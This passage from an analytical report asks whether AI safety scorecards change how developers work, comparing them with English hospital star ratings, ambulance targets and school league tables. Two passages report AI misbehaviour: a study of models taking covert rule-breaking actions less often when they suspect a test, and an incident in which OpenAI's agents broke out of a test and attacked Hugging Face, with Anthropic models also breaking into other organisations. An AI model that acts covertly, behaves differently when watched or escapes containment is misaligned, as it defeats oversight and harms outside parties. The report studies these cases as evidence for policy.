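| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Most of the apparent drop in the average score came from a change in which companies were included. Among the seven companies that reported on themselves both times, the average hardly moved because large gains and losses cancelled out. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The other five fell, including OpenAI, which dropped 14 points to 35, and Meta, which dropped 29 points to 31.

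Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18, but it also stopped writing its own report. Reports that the researchers wrote scored less than half as much on average as those from companies. Who wrote the report doesn't explain the whole gap. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, compared with 3.5 for the others.

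The fairest comparison would use the same companies and only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues looked at how companies' answers on these had changed, but they give examples instead of an average score. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used for training, but in 2025 it gave only their type and the total hours. Mistral released the weights of its main 2024 model but not those of its 2025 model. Stricter indicators can't explain these changes, so some companies did become less open. The examples don't show how common this was, since the researchers picked them to illustrate the decline.

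Companies could also raise their scores quickly by answering more fully. After the researchers sent out draft scores in August 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, mostly within about two months. That is hardly enough time to overhaul data collection or safety testing, but it is enough to describe them better. IBM, the highest scorer in the index's history, followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. This was a sensible approach, not gaming, because the index is meant to measure disclosure, but it fits the view that scores mainly change what companies write.

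One of the new indicators covers the security of model weights, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent theft well enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues say that their index led some of them to disclose this for the first time. Even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, earned it. A company could earn the point by describing defences it already had, so the point is not evidence that security improved.

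### Safety grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute grades practices as well as disclosure, so its index should reveal more about safety work than an index that grades only disclosure. The table shows each company's overall grade since the first edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
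| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Five of the six original companies got a higher grade in the second edition than in the first. However, the institute had cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed many of them, so the higher grades may not mean that the companies had improved. The last two editions are much easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta improved its grade. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept theirs, and the other four got lower grades.

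OpenAI's lower grade may mean very little, since its score was only 0.02 points short of a C+. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could have made that much difference. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators in the Current Harms domain equally, failing both new ones would lower a company's overall score by about 0.15 points at most. That is too little to explain the falls in xAI's and DeepSeek's scores. A D starts at 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. Reviewers can choose their own weights, though, and one alarmed by an incident could have marked a company down much further.

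xAI is a difficult case for anyone who expects rankings to pull up the worst performers. It had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition, but in 2026 it did not respond. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make abusive images. By not answering, xAI lost credit on the indicator for survey participation and left the reviewers to rely on public evidence, so its fall probably reflects both its conduct and its silence. Either way, three editions of public grades did not keep it engaged.

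Meta's record differs between scorecards. The institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework, more testing inside and outside the company, and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Meta also answered the survey in 2026. Yet its transparency score had almost halved between 2024 and 2025. Meta's leaders may have had a separate reason to write a framework, such as the approaching legal deadlines in California and the EU, but no similar reason to publish details of how they trained their models. That is more likely than a simple wish for better ratings, which would probably have led them to try to protect both.

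The law probably also contributed to an improvement at Google DeepMind. The institute praised the company for adding harmful manipulation, among other risks, to its safety framework. Wan and colleagues had cited the same addition as evidence of the influence of the EU's code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. One of them helped write the code, so he knew it well but was not a neutral judge of its influence. If the researchers are right, the institute gave Google DeepMind credit on its scorecard for a change that the EU had prompted.

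Companies have been slow to publish their whistleblowing policies, even though the index has scored this repeatedly. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy. A year later Anthropic had too, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details but not published a policy. Publishing an existing policy takes almost no effort, so more companies would presumably have done it by now if the grades mattered a great deal to them.

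Companies have improved even less on the most demanding indicators. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and the best grade for Existential Safety in July 2026 was a D+. Several leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause development, even though the strength of those pledges affects their grades. This makes it unlikely that the index has strongly affected the work it scores, but it may have had a weak effect. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without it, and they might have weakened more of their commitments or done so sooner.

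### Whether a scorecard was the reason

Bommasani and colleagues note that companies rarely explain why they change their practices and usually have several reasons. The clearest cases where a scorecard was one of those reasons involve documents. For example, AI21 Labs wrote its missing model card while taking part in the transparency index, and some developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer saying that one of these scorecards led it to change how it tests, secures or releases a model. This is only weak evidence that the scorecards had no such effect, since a company would usually prefer to present an improvement as its own idea.

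Interviews can overcome some of this reluctance. For a 2022 study of an index that ranked 26 internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression, Lauren Kogen read the publisher's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Bommasani and colleagues report that she concluded the index had clearly influenced companies and was useful to campaigners. Nobody has published a comparable study of an AI safety scorecard. Such a study would need to allow for people tending to give a rating more or less credit than it deserves.

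A reader could easily mistake the sequence of events around one early scorecard for an effect. On 27 October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI developers. Six companies published their safety policies the same day because the government had asked them to. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, then compared the policies with the recommendations. They gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it failed to meet.

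Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The reviewers' most urgent request was for policies on "responsible capability scaling", now called safety frameworks. Only Anthropic had published one. OpenAI published its own less than two months later, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by early 2025 all six companies had one.

The review may have added some pressure, but the companies had stronger reasons to act, so the scores and dates alone are not good evidence that it worked. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing their policies when the review took place. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and they did so around that deadline.

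A company could not have learned much about its safety work from some of the review's other scores. Anthropic lost points for its treatment of training data partly because it seemed to have read a question about all data as a question about users' data. All six companies met the recommendation to conduct research that advances AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that the recommendation was too vague. An indicator that every company already satisfies gives none of them a reason to do more, even if the work it describes is valuable.

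### Whether unscored work fell

No published study measures whether a safety scorecard has led an AI developer to do less of the work that isn't scored. A researcher would need to know how many people and how much computing power the company devoted to each kind of safety work before and after it was graded, and the largest developers don't publish this.

The 2025 transparency index already scores developers on something close to it. One indicator covers how a developer divides its computing power between teams, and another covers how it organises the staff who build and release its main model. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek answered the question about computing power, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs published an organisational chart. On the nine computing indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points and Google earned one, for naming its computing provider. The index therefore gives developers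 an incentive to disclose some of the evidence needed, but the developers that matter most for this question have not responded.

Published research gives a partial view of how companies divide their effort. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It found few or no papers on some topics, such as the risks from several AI systems interacting. This period ended before the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, so the study could serve as a baseline for the index but can't show the index's effects.

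*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025. Researchers at five large developers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. Displacement would produce roughly this pattern, because the best-known safety scorecards give a lot of credit for testing before release. But most of the period predates those scorecards, and companies had other reasons to test more, including their models' growing abilities and pressure from governments.

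Counting papers is also an imperfect way to find displacement because the Future of Life Institute gives credit for publishing technical safety research. A company could publish more papers while neglecting its servers, or move researchers to confidential security work and appear to be doing less. A list of publications would not clearly show either change.

### When a better score needs no extra safety work

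*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether greater capability alone raises a model's score on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. If it does, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in its product as progress on safety. Studies of safety benchmarks mostly address this problem rather than whether scores distort safety work, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of such distortion.

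The researchers first built a single measure of capability from the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of results on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation between them. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capability and by safety score and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

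Two popular tests of "alignment", meaning how well a model's answers match people's preferences, correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as the capability tests were. The computing power used to train a model predicted its results on the two tests almost equally well. The Future of Life Institute now uses the Arena leaderboard to identify the companies with the most capable models, not to grade their safety.

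Ren and colleagues also found high correlations between capability and scores on many other safety benchmarks, but they do not claim that a low correlation makes a benchmark good. A test could be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing important. Nor does a high correlation prove that safety work has no effect on the score, since more capable models may come from companies that also do more safety work. Some of the same researchers later designed a test that separates honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, so a model can be honest even when it is mistaken. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

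A benchmark whose scores rise automatically with capability is misleading, but it gives a developer little reason to take engineers away from unscored work. In the two-task model, the company receives the reward without doing any more scored work. The scores could still do harm if they convinced executives that their models were becoming safer and that they could spend less on safety, much as falling injury rates reassured BP's managers. Ren and colleagues studied models and tests, so their results cannot show whether this has happened at any company.

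Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to train OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

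If a scorecard used such a test, a developer could get a much better score without an equal improvement in how its model normally behaves. This would not necessarily be gaming, because the developer may have been trying to make the model honest and may not have wanted it to recognise tests. It would be displacement only if the developer had taken people off other work to do the training. The findings make scores less trustworthy as evidence of safety, but they don't show how a company divides its staff.

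### OpenAI's lead in risk assessment and the July 2026 attack

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and variety of outside testers. The lead was small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. Days later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its reviewers could not have considered the attack. They could in principle have noticed the weakness behind it, but the indicators for risk assessment gave them little reason to look for it.

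Those six indicators cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, whether it runs human uplift trials, whether outsiders review its tests, whether outsiders test the model themselves, and whether it pays people who find flaws. None measures whether the company can contain a model during a test. A company can be very good at finding out what its agents can do and still be bad at keeping them inside the test environment. If containment is weak, more testing can increase the danger, because each test of a capable agent is another chance for something to go wrong.

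The most relevant indicator was in another domain, Existential Safety, and covers the technical controls a company uses to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when it uses its models internally. OpenAI received a D+ in that domain, although the grade also reflects three other indicators. Readers of the whole index would therefore have had some warning, which the risk assessment ranking alone did not provide. The Safety Frameworks domain also addresses containment, but there the reviewers assess what a company has published about its plans.

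The reviewers warned that the risks of using models inside companies "remain under-examined", and noted that outsiders had finished testing an OpenAI model only after the company's staff were already using it widely. They knew this because OpenAI, unlike the other companies, had disclosed it. Few of the questions in the institute's survey could have told them more. Only three concerned the internal use of models, compared with sixteen on whistleblowing policies.

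Even if the institute had asked OpenAI to describe its controls on test environments, the company could have given an honest and impressive answer without knowing that the controls would fail. The indicator on independent review could have helped if reviewers had examined both a company's tests and the systems it ran them on. The new indicator on serious incidents will presumably cover the attack in a later edition, but it can only lower a company's grade after the harm is done.

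The case therefore shows a gap in what the institute measured. It would be an example of displacement only if OpenAI had cut back its work on containment to earn a better grade, and there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI may have spent more on containment every year and still fallen behind because its agents were becoming more capable. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests, so the weakness may have come from how developers commonly test their agents rather than from one company's pursuit of a grade.

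## What ratings and targets did to hospitals, ambulance services and schools

Public services have a much longer record with ratings than AI developers do. In 2001 the British government began to rate England's National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other local services. The NHS is tax-funded and provides most of the country's health care. By the middle of the decade the ratings covered about 600 trusts. This is probably the most studied case of a government imposing standard ratings on many organisations at once. Scotland and Wales ran very similar services without ratings, which gives some idea of what would have happened in England otherwise. Nobody knows what the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would have done without it.

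### Star ratings for English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, each rated trust received between zero and three stars a year. The score combined about 50 measures, including a few "key targets" that mattered most, according to Bevan and Hood (2006) in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Unlike most indicators on an AI scorecard, a target sets a level to reach by a certain date. For hospital trusts, six of the nine key targets were about waiting times, according to Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) in *Naming and shaming*. The other three were balanced finances, clean hospitals and better working lives for staff.

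The best-known target limited how long anyone could wait for non-emergency treatment, such as a hip replacement, after a specialist put them on the waiting list. In 2000 the government announced that the limit would fall from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, in three-month steps. The limit kept falling after the star ratings ended and reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a post from the Office of Health Economics.

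A trust that missed its key targets could get no stars, and the government publicly named trusts with no stars as failing. Twelve hospital trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control.

Reported waits fell sharply. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

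Bevan and Hood doubted that anyone could tell how much of this was real. A trust that reported meeting a target might have done what the government wanted, or it might have neglected work that no target covered, altered its figures, or met the target in a way that defeated its purpose. For example, the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, so in many places patients could not book more than 48 hours ahead. Bevan and Hood call all three unwanted responses gaming, although neglecting other work is displacement.

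A single score could also hide large differences within a trust, so a trust with three stars could still have a dangerous clinical service. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target became part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Services had missed the target for years before their stars depended on it, so the target alone was evidently not enough.

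Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes. Without tampering, a graph of response times should slope down fairly smoothly past eight minutes, because a journey of eight minutes and ten seconds is about as likely as one of seven minutes and fifty. The graphs from these trusts could show a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified journeys that took between eight and nine minutes.

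Other problems with the data would not have produced a spike. Trusts disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, so Category A made up less than 10% of emergency calls in some places and more than half in others. It was also unclear when the clock should start. Taking up to a minute off some recorded times would probably not move a service from 40% to 70%, but starting the clock later would shorten all of them. These problems make it hard to tell how much faster the ambulances really became.

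Some ambulance services allegedly met the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns. If so, they did reach more people within eight minutes, but people in rural areas waited longer, which is closer to displacement than to gaming. Some patients in urgent need also got lower priority than less serious cases that counted as Category A.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Hospitals also had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23% of patients spent longer than that in the emergency department. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming in. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

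Patients remembered longer waits than hospitals recorded. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of people were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but hospital records may also have been inaccurate, because many hospitals used record systems older than the target. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement.

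Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other people. Hospitals also had a target of finding a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Similar practices continued after the star ratings ended. Edwards and Black (2023) describe emergency departments moving patients to potentially unsuitable accommodation just before the four hours run out.

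These reports don't show how common the practices were, or whether patients were worse off overall. Critics had predicted that hospitals would neglect work the four-hour target did not cover, or make waits look shorter than they were. Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested for several effects of both kinds in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009) and found no evidence of any, although waits had fallen dramatically. This is important evidence that a strong target doesn't always displace other work. However, a study of hospital statistics can miss harm they don't record, such as an ambulance being delayed in a queue.

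The four-hour target for emergency departments seems to have saved lives, even though it distorted medical decisions. Many patients left just before the limit. This bunching is less suspicious than in the ambulance case, because a doctor who hurries to meet the limit really does shorten the wait, whereas nobody can speed up an ambulance journey that has already ended. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the bunching to estimate the target's effects. They concluded that, for the patients it affected, the target cut waits by about 19 minutes and deaths by about 14%. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, perhaps sometimes just to meet the target.

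### England compared with Scotland

Around 1999 the British government handed control of health and education to new governments in Scotland and Wales, which soon made different choices from England. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares how care changed in England and Scotland between 1997–99 and 2000–04 to estimate what England's waiting-time targets achieved. Scotland kept its own waiting-time limit at 12 months until 2003, did not publish waiting times for each hospital, and did not threaten managers' jobs. The table shows the change in England relative to Scotland.

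| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for non-emergency treatment | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Wait that nine-tenths of patients exceeded | 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Length of stay in hospital | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
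| Deaths within 30 days, emergency heart attack admissions | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Hospitals therefore seem to have shortened the queue mainly by treating more people, and not by sending patients home sooner or taking fewer emergencies. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that England's share of long waits fell relative to Scotland's in both published and unpublished data, although the comparison was sensitive to which data were used.

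England might have improved for some other reason, so Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of patients on its list who would exceed the limit unless it treated them in the next three months. An increase of one percentage point led an average hospital to admit about 40 more patients a quarter. The hospital also removed about 14 more people from the list and suspended about eight more, which paused the count of their waiting time.

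Some of this may have been routine, since a hospital should remove patients who have died or been treated elsewhere. Propper and colleagues found no link between pressure to meet the targets and death rates, and concluded that the removals and suspensions were either better management or too rare to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledged that their figures covered only people whom hospitals had treated, and some of those removed may never have been treated. The lack of a link also makes it less likely that the targets caused the fall in England's death rates.

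Comparisons of death rates do not detect serious harm that isn't fatal, such as loss of sight. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that a major hospital had met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and the true number is probably higher. This is a clear case of displacement, because the hospital did see new patients sooner, but at the expense of existing patients. We can't tell from one hospital how often this happened elsewhere.

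### England compared with Wales

Wales had targets for waiting times too, but missing them had few consequences. Managers believed that hospitals with long waits would get extra money. The Welsh government allowed some trusts to exceed the limits without telling the public. In 2003–04 it expected each trust to meet 104 targets, so it was hard to know which mattered. Health funding grew at a similar rate in England and Wales, so comparing them let Besley and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of England's public ratings and sanctions.

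The data are the waiting lists of English and Welsh trusts at the end of each quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. In a typical English trust, the first three limits eliminated waits of more than 18, 15 and 12 months. The nine-month limit reduced the number of people who had waited between nine and 12 months by 67%.

At first, hospitals achieved this partly by making other people wait longer. After the 18- and 15-month limits took effect, more patients had been waiting between three and nine months. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* calls this "tail gunning", because each year hospitals concentrated on the long waits that could make them miss that year's target or the next. Besley and colleagues estimate that without it, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years. This effect had disappeared by the fourth year, probably because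 hospitals could not keep meeting a falling limit just by reordering the queue.

Propper and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals had reordered their waiting lists, although the shortest waits did get slightly longer. The studies used different comparison countries, and Propper and colleagues looked at how long treated patients had waited, while Besley and colleagues counted people still waiting.

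Besley and colleagues also found little sign of wider harm to patients. They suggest that this was partly because the star ratings covered deaths, readmissions and patient surveys as well as waiting times. Inspectors also visited hospitals. A trust that neglected everything except its waiting list therefore risked losing stars.

### Welsh schools without league tables

Hospitals faced ratings, dismissals and new money at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publicity. Schools provide a cleaner test because Wales stopped publishing comparisons between them and changed little else. From 1992 the government published tables of exam results for secondary schools in England and Wales. Newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils who got grade C or better in at least five GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the Welsh government announced that it would stop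 publishing the tables. Welsh pupils still sat GCSEs, and inspectors still visited their schools.

*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) matched Welsh schools with similar English ones and compared pupils' progress between the ages of 14 and 16. After Wales stopped publishing school league tables, its results fell behind by 1.92 GCSE grades per pupil, or about one grade lower in two subjects. The share of pupils with five good grades was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Results in Wales were still rising, but more slowly than in England.

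Schools in the top quarter of the tables did not suffer, presumably because a school near the top has little to fear from a table. The effect was largest in schools with the poorest pupils and those with the lowest earlier results. Similarly, American companies with poor environmental ratings were found to have improved most.

The study also provides some evidence against gaming. A school that cared only about its ranking would concentrate on pupils who might raise a D to a C, since raising a B to an A would not help. If schools had done this, abolishing the tables should have affected the share of pupils with five good grades much more than pupils' total GCSE points, which newspapers did not use to rank schools. It affected both about equally. But both measures come from the same exams, so they can't show whether the tables had displaced creative thinking or anything else GCSEs did not test.

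Changes in qualifications could explain part of the result. The gap between England and Wales peaked at 3.88 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.03 in 2008. England had introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005, two years before Wales, and these counted towards the totals. Burgess and colleagues think this mattered little because they supplied only a small share of pupils' points.

Welsh schools could still publish their own results. The researchers checked 17 secondary schools in Cardiff and found that 12 did. The other five had significantly lower results than the local average. Parents could therefore still find many schools' results, but no longer in one official table that included the weakest schools. This suggests that comparing schools has an effect beyond that of disclosing their results.

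Wales also relied more on professionals' goodwill in running its hospitals. Bevan and Wilson (2013) combined the evidence on schools and hospitals in *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?* and concluded that England's "naming and shaming" had produced better reported results than Wales's "trust and altruism" on the goals each government cared about most.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

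The British government funded all the trusts and schools in these comparisons and could punish them in ways that the publisher of an AI scorecard cannot. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler studied a rating whose publisher had no such power. An employers' cooperative in Wisconsin had published a report comparing the safety and quality of 24 hospitals. The hospitals were not government bodies, and the cooperative could not dismiss their managers. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

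Hospitals in the public report started more work to improve their care than those given private reports, especially in areas where they had scored badly. If hospitals had only lacked information about their performance, the private reports should have worked about as well. In a follow-up two years later, Hibbard and colleagues found that care had improved too. Hospitals in the public report had expected it to affect their public image, and surveys suggested that it did, but they did not lose a noticeable share of their patients to competitors. They seem to have acted more to protect their reputations than their income.

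The cooperative did not choose its 24 hospitals at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The first study also relied on hospitals' own accounts of what they were doing, and hospitals that had just received bad publicity had a reason to exaggerate.

Many published ratings achieve less than the star ratings did. Besley and colleagues cite reviews of American health care which found that publication often had little effect and that patients rarely used the information to switch hospitals. Hibbard argues that a report damages reputations only if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide audience, is easy to understand, and is repeated so that people can see who has improved. The star ratings met all four conditions.

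### England's league tables since 2025

England returned to public rankings in September 2025, when NHS England published new league tables of trusts, which the government plans to update every quarter. The tables sort trusts into four segments, from the best performers in segment 1 to those with the most serious problems in segment 4. High-performing trusts get more autonomy, and poor performers may face outside intervention. A trust that is running a deficit generally cannot rise above segment 3, so finances carry extra weight, much as they did when they were a key target. Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London, came first in the opening table for hospital trusts. Its rank is hard to interpret because its work is very different from that of a general hospital with a large emergency department.

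Russell Mannion, a professor who studies the health service, warned before the launch that England was about to repeat the star ratings. In *What a performance*, he accepts that the ratings, along with extra funding, helped to reduce waiting times, but says that researchers identified at least 20 harmful side effects. Some trusts neglected important care that the ratings did not measure. Pressure to meet targets sometimes led to staff being bullied. Trusts with few stars also reported that recruiting was harder, because health professionals did not want to join an organisation with a reputation for failure.

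A bad rating is supposed to make an organisation improve, but if it also drives away the staff needed to do that, the worst performers may be unable to improve. The studies of waiting times and exam results suggest that the pressure to improve usually outweighed this effect, but they measured averages, which could hide a few trusts or schools that got worse.

Nobody seems to have published a study yet of how the new tables have affected care. Changes in rank can't show the effect, because a trust can only move up if another moves down. Researchers could again compare England with Scotland or Wales, though their policies have diverged from England's in many other ways since 1999.

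### What depended on sanctions, auditing and the choice of measure

Results that counted towards a rating or ranking improved in all of these cases, at least on paper. Where researchers could compare strong and weak performers, the weak ones usually responded more. Evidence of displacement is much less consistent. It appeared in the eye clinic and perhaps in rural ambulance services, but not in the national statistics on deaths and emergency care. This is a better record than American nursing homes had in 2002. Money may be part of the reason, since Propper and colleagues note that funding was generous when English hospitals were reorganising.

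Organisations responded more when someone had something to lose. Welsh hospitals had targets and growing budgets but improved much less than English ones, and English ambulance services improved quickly only after their target counted towards their star ratings. The Wisconsin hospitals responded without dismissals, so dismissals were not essential. The stakes for schools were somewhere in between, because schools that lost pupils also lost funding.

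The reliability of the figures depended on who produced them. Ambulance services recorded their own response times, while outside examiners marked GCSEs, so a school could not change a D to a C itself. The Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Nobody audited the star-rating data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and suggest that it may have suited the government, which wanted good results as much as the trusts did. They recommend regular audits, in-person visits, and some randomness in what the government checks. A publisher that wants to show that its rating works may be reluctant to take these steps.

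The choice of measure affected which patients and pupils benefited. The eye clinic's target covered only first appointments, so patients who needed follow-ups lost out. A pass mark also gives an organisation no reason to do better than the mark. Bevan and Hood found that ambulance services aimed to reach 75% of urgent calls in time, but no more. If a government bases next year's target on this year's result, managers have a reason to hold back, as Soviet factory directors did when they exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%. For waiting times, England largely avoided this by announcing limits years ahead and applying the same ones to every hospital, so doing well one year did not give a hospital a harder target the next.

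## How AI developers' incentives differ from those of public bodies

The British government funded England's hospitals, rated them, and could dismiss the managers of those that did badly. The publisher of an AI scorecard can only rate developers. The table compares a hospital trust under the star ratings of 2001 to 2005 with an AI developer on a scorecard today. A score is "weaker" if it gives the organisation less reason to improve what the score is meant to measure.

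| | Hospital trust | AI developer | Strength of the score | Displacement and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the money | The government, which also publishes the rating | Investors and customers | Weaker | Less of both |
| What a bad score costs the person in charge | Possibly their job | Embarrassment, perhaps some sales | Weaker | Less of both |
| Whether it can refuse or leave | No | It can withhold evidence, and sometimes avoid a score | Weaker | More gaming, by choosing what to disclose |
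| What rivals gain if it slows down | Very little | Customers, staff and investment | Weaker | More displacement |
| Who designs the measure | The government, which wants good results | Mostly outsiders, who don't need good results | Stronger if companies respect the publisher, weaker if they don't | Less gaming of anything the publisher can check |
| Whether it can train its product on the test | No, though it can alter its records | Yes, when the score comes from testing a model | Weaker | More gaming |

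### Money, jobs and refusing to take part

Hospital managers had to care about the ratings because the government that paid them did. AI developers depend on investors and customers, who mostly want capable models. Anthropic had a safety grade of C+ when investors put $65 billion into it in a single funding round. The round valued the company at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

A top grade brings a developer little benefit, whereas three stars gave a hospital more freedom from central control. Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that large developers try to avoid the bottom of the transparency ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. Some companies can tolerate even the bottom, since xAI came joint last in that ranking and then got an F from the Future of Life Institute. But because the reward for a high grade is weak, developers also divert less effort from work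 that isn't scored.

Half of the chief executives whose hospital trusts got no stars in 2001 lost their jobs. No scorecard publisher can remove the head of an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so other investors could not remove him over a poor grade. Governments can punish developers severely for reasons other than a poor safety grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The order relied on export controls and national security, so a better safety grade might not have prevented it.

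A developer can't stop anyone from grading it, but it can make grading harder. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted for the 2025 transparency index, ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, took no part and got no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A hospital trust that gave similar reasons for not taking part would still have received a star rating.

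Developers can also dispute the publisher's right to judge them. Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 safety index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because those companies' customers add the safety controls. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A developer can tell customers that its grade is a campaigner's opinion, whereas hospital managers had to accept their star ratings even if they thought them unfair.

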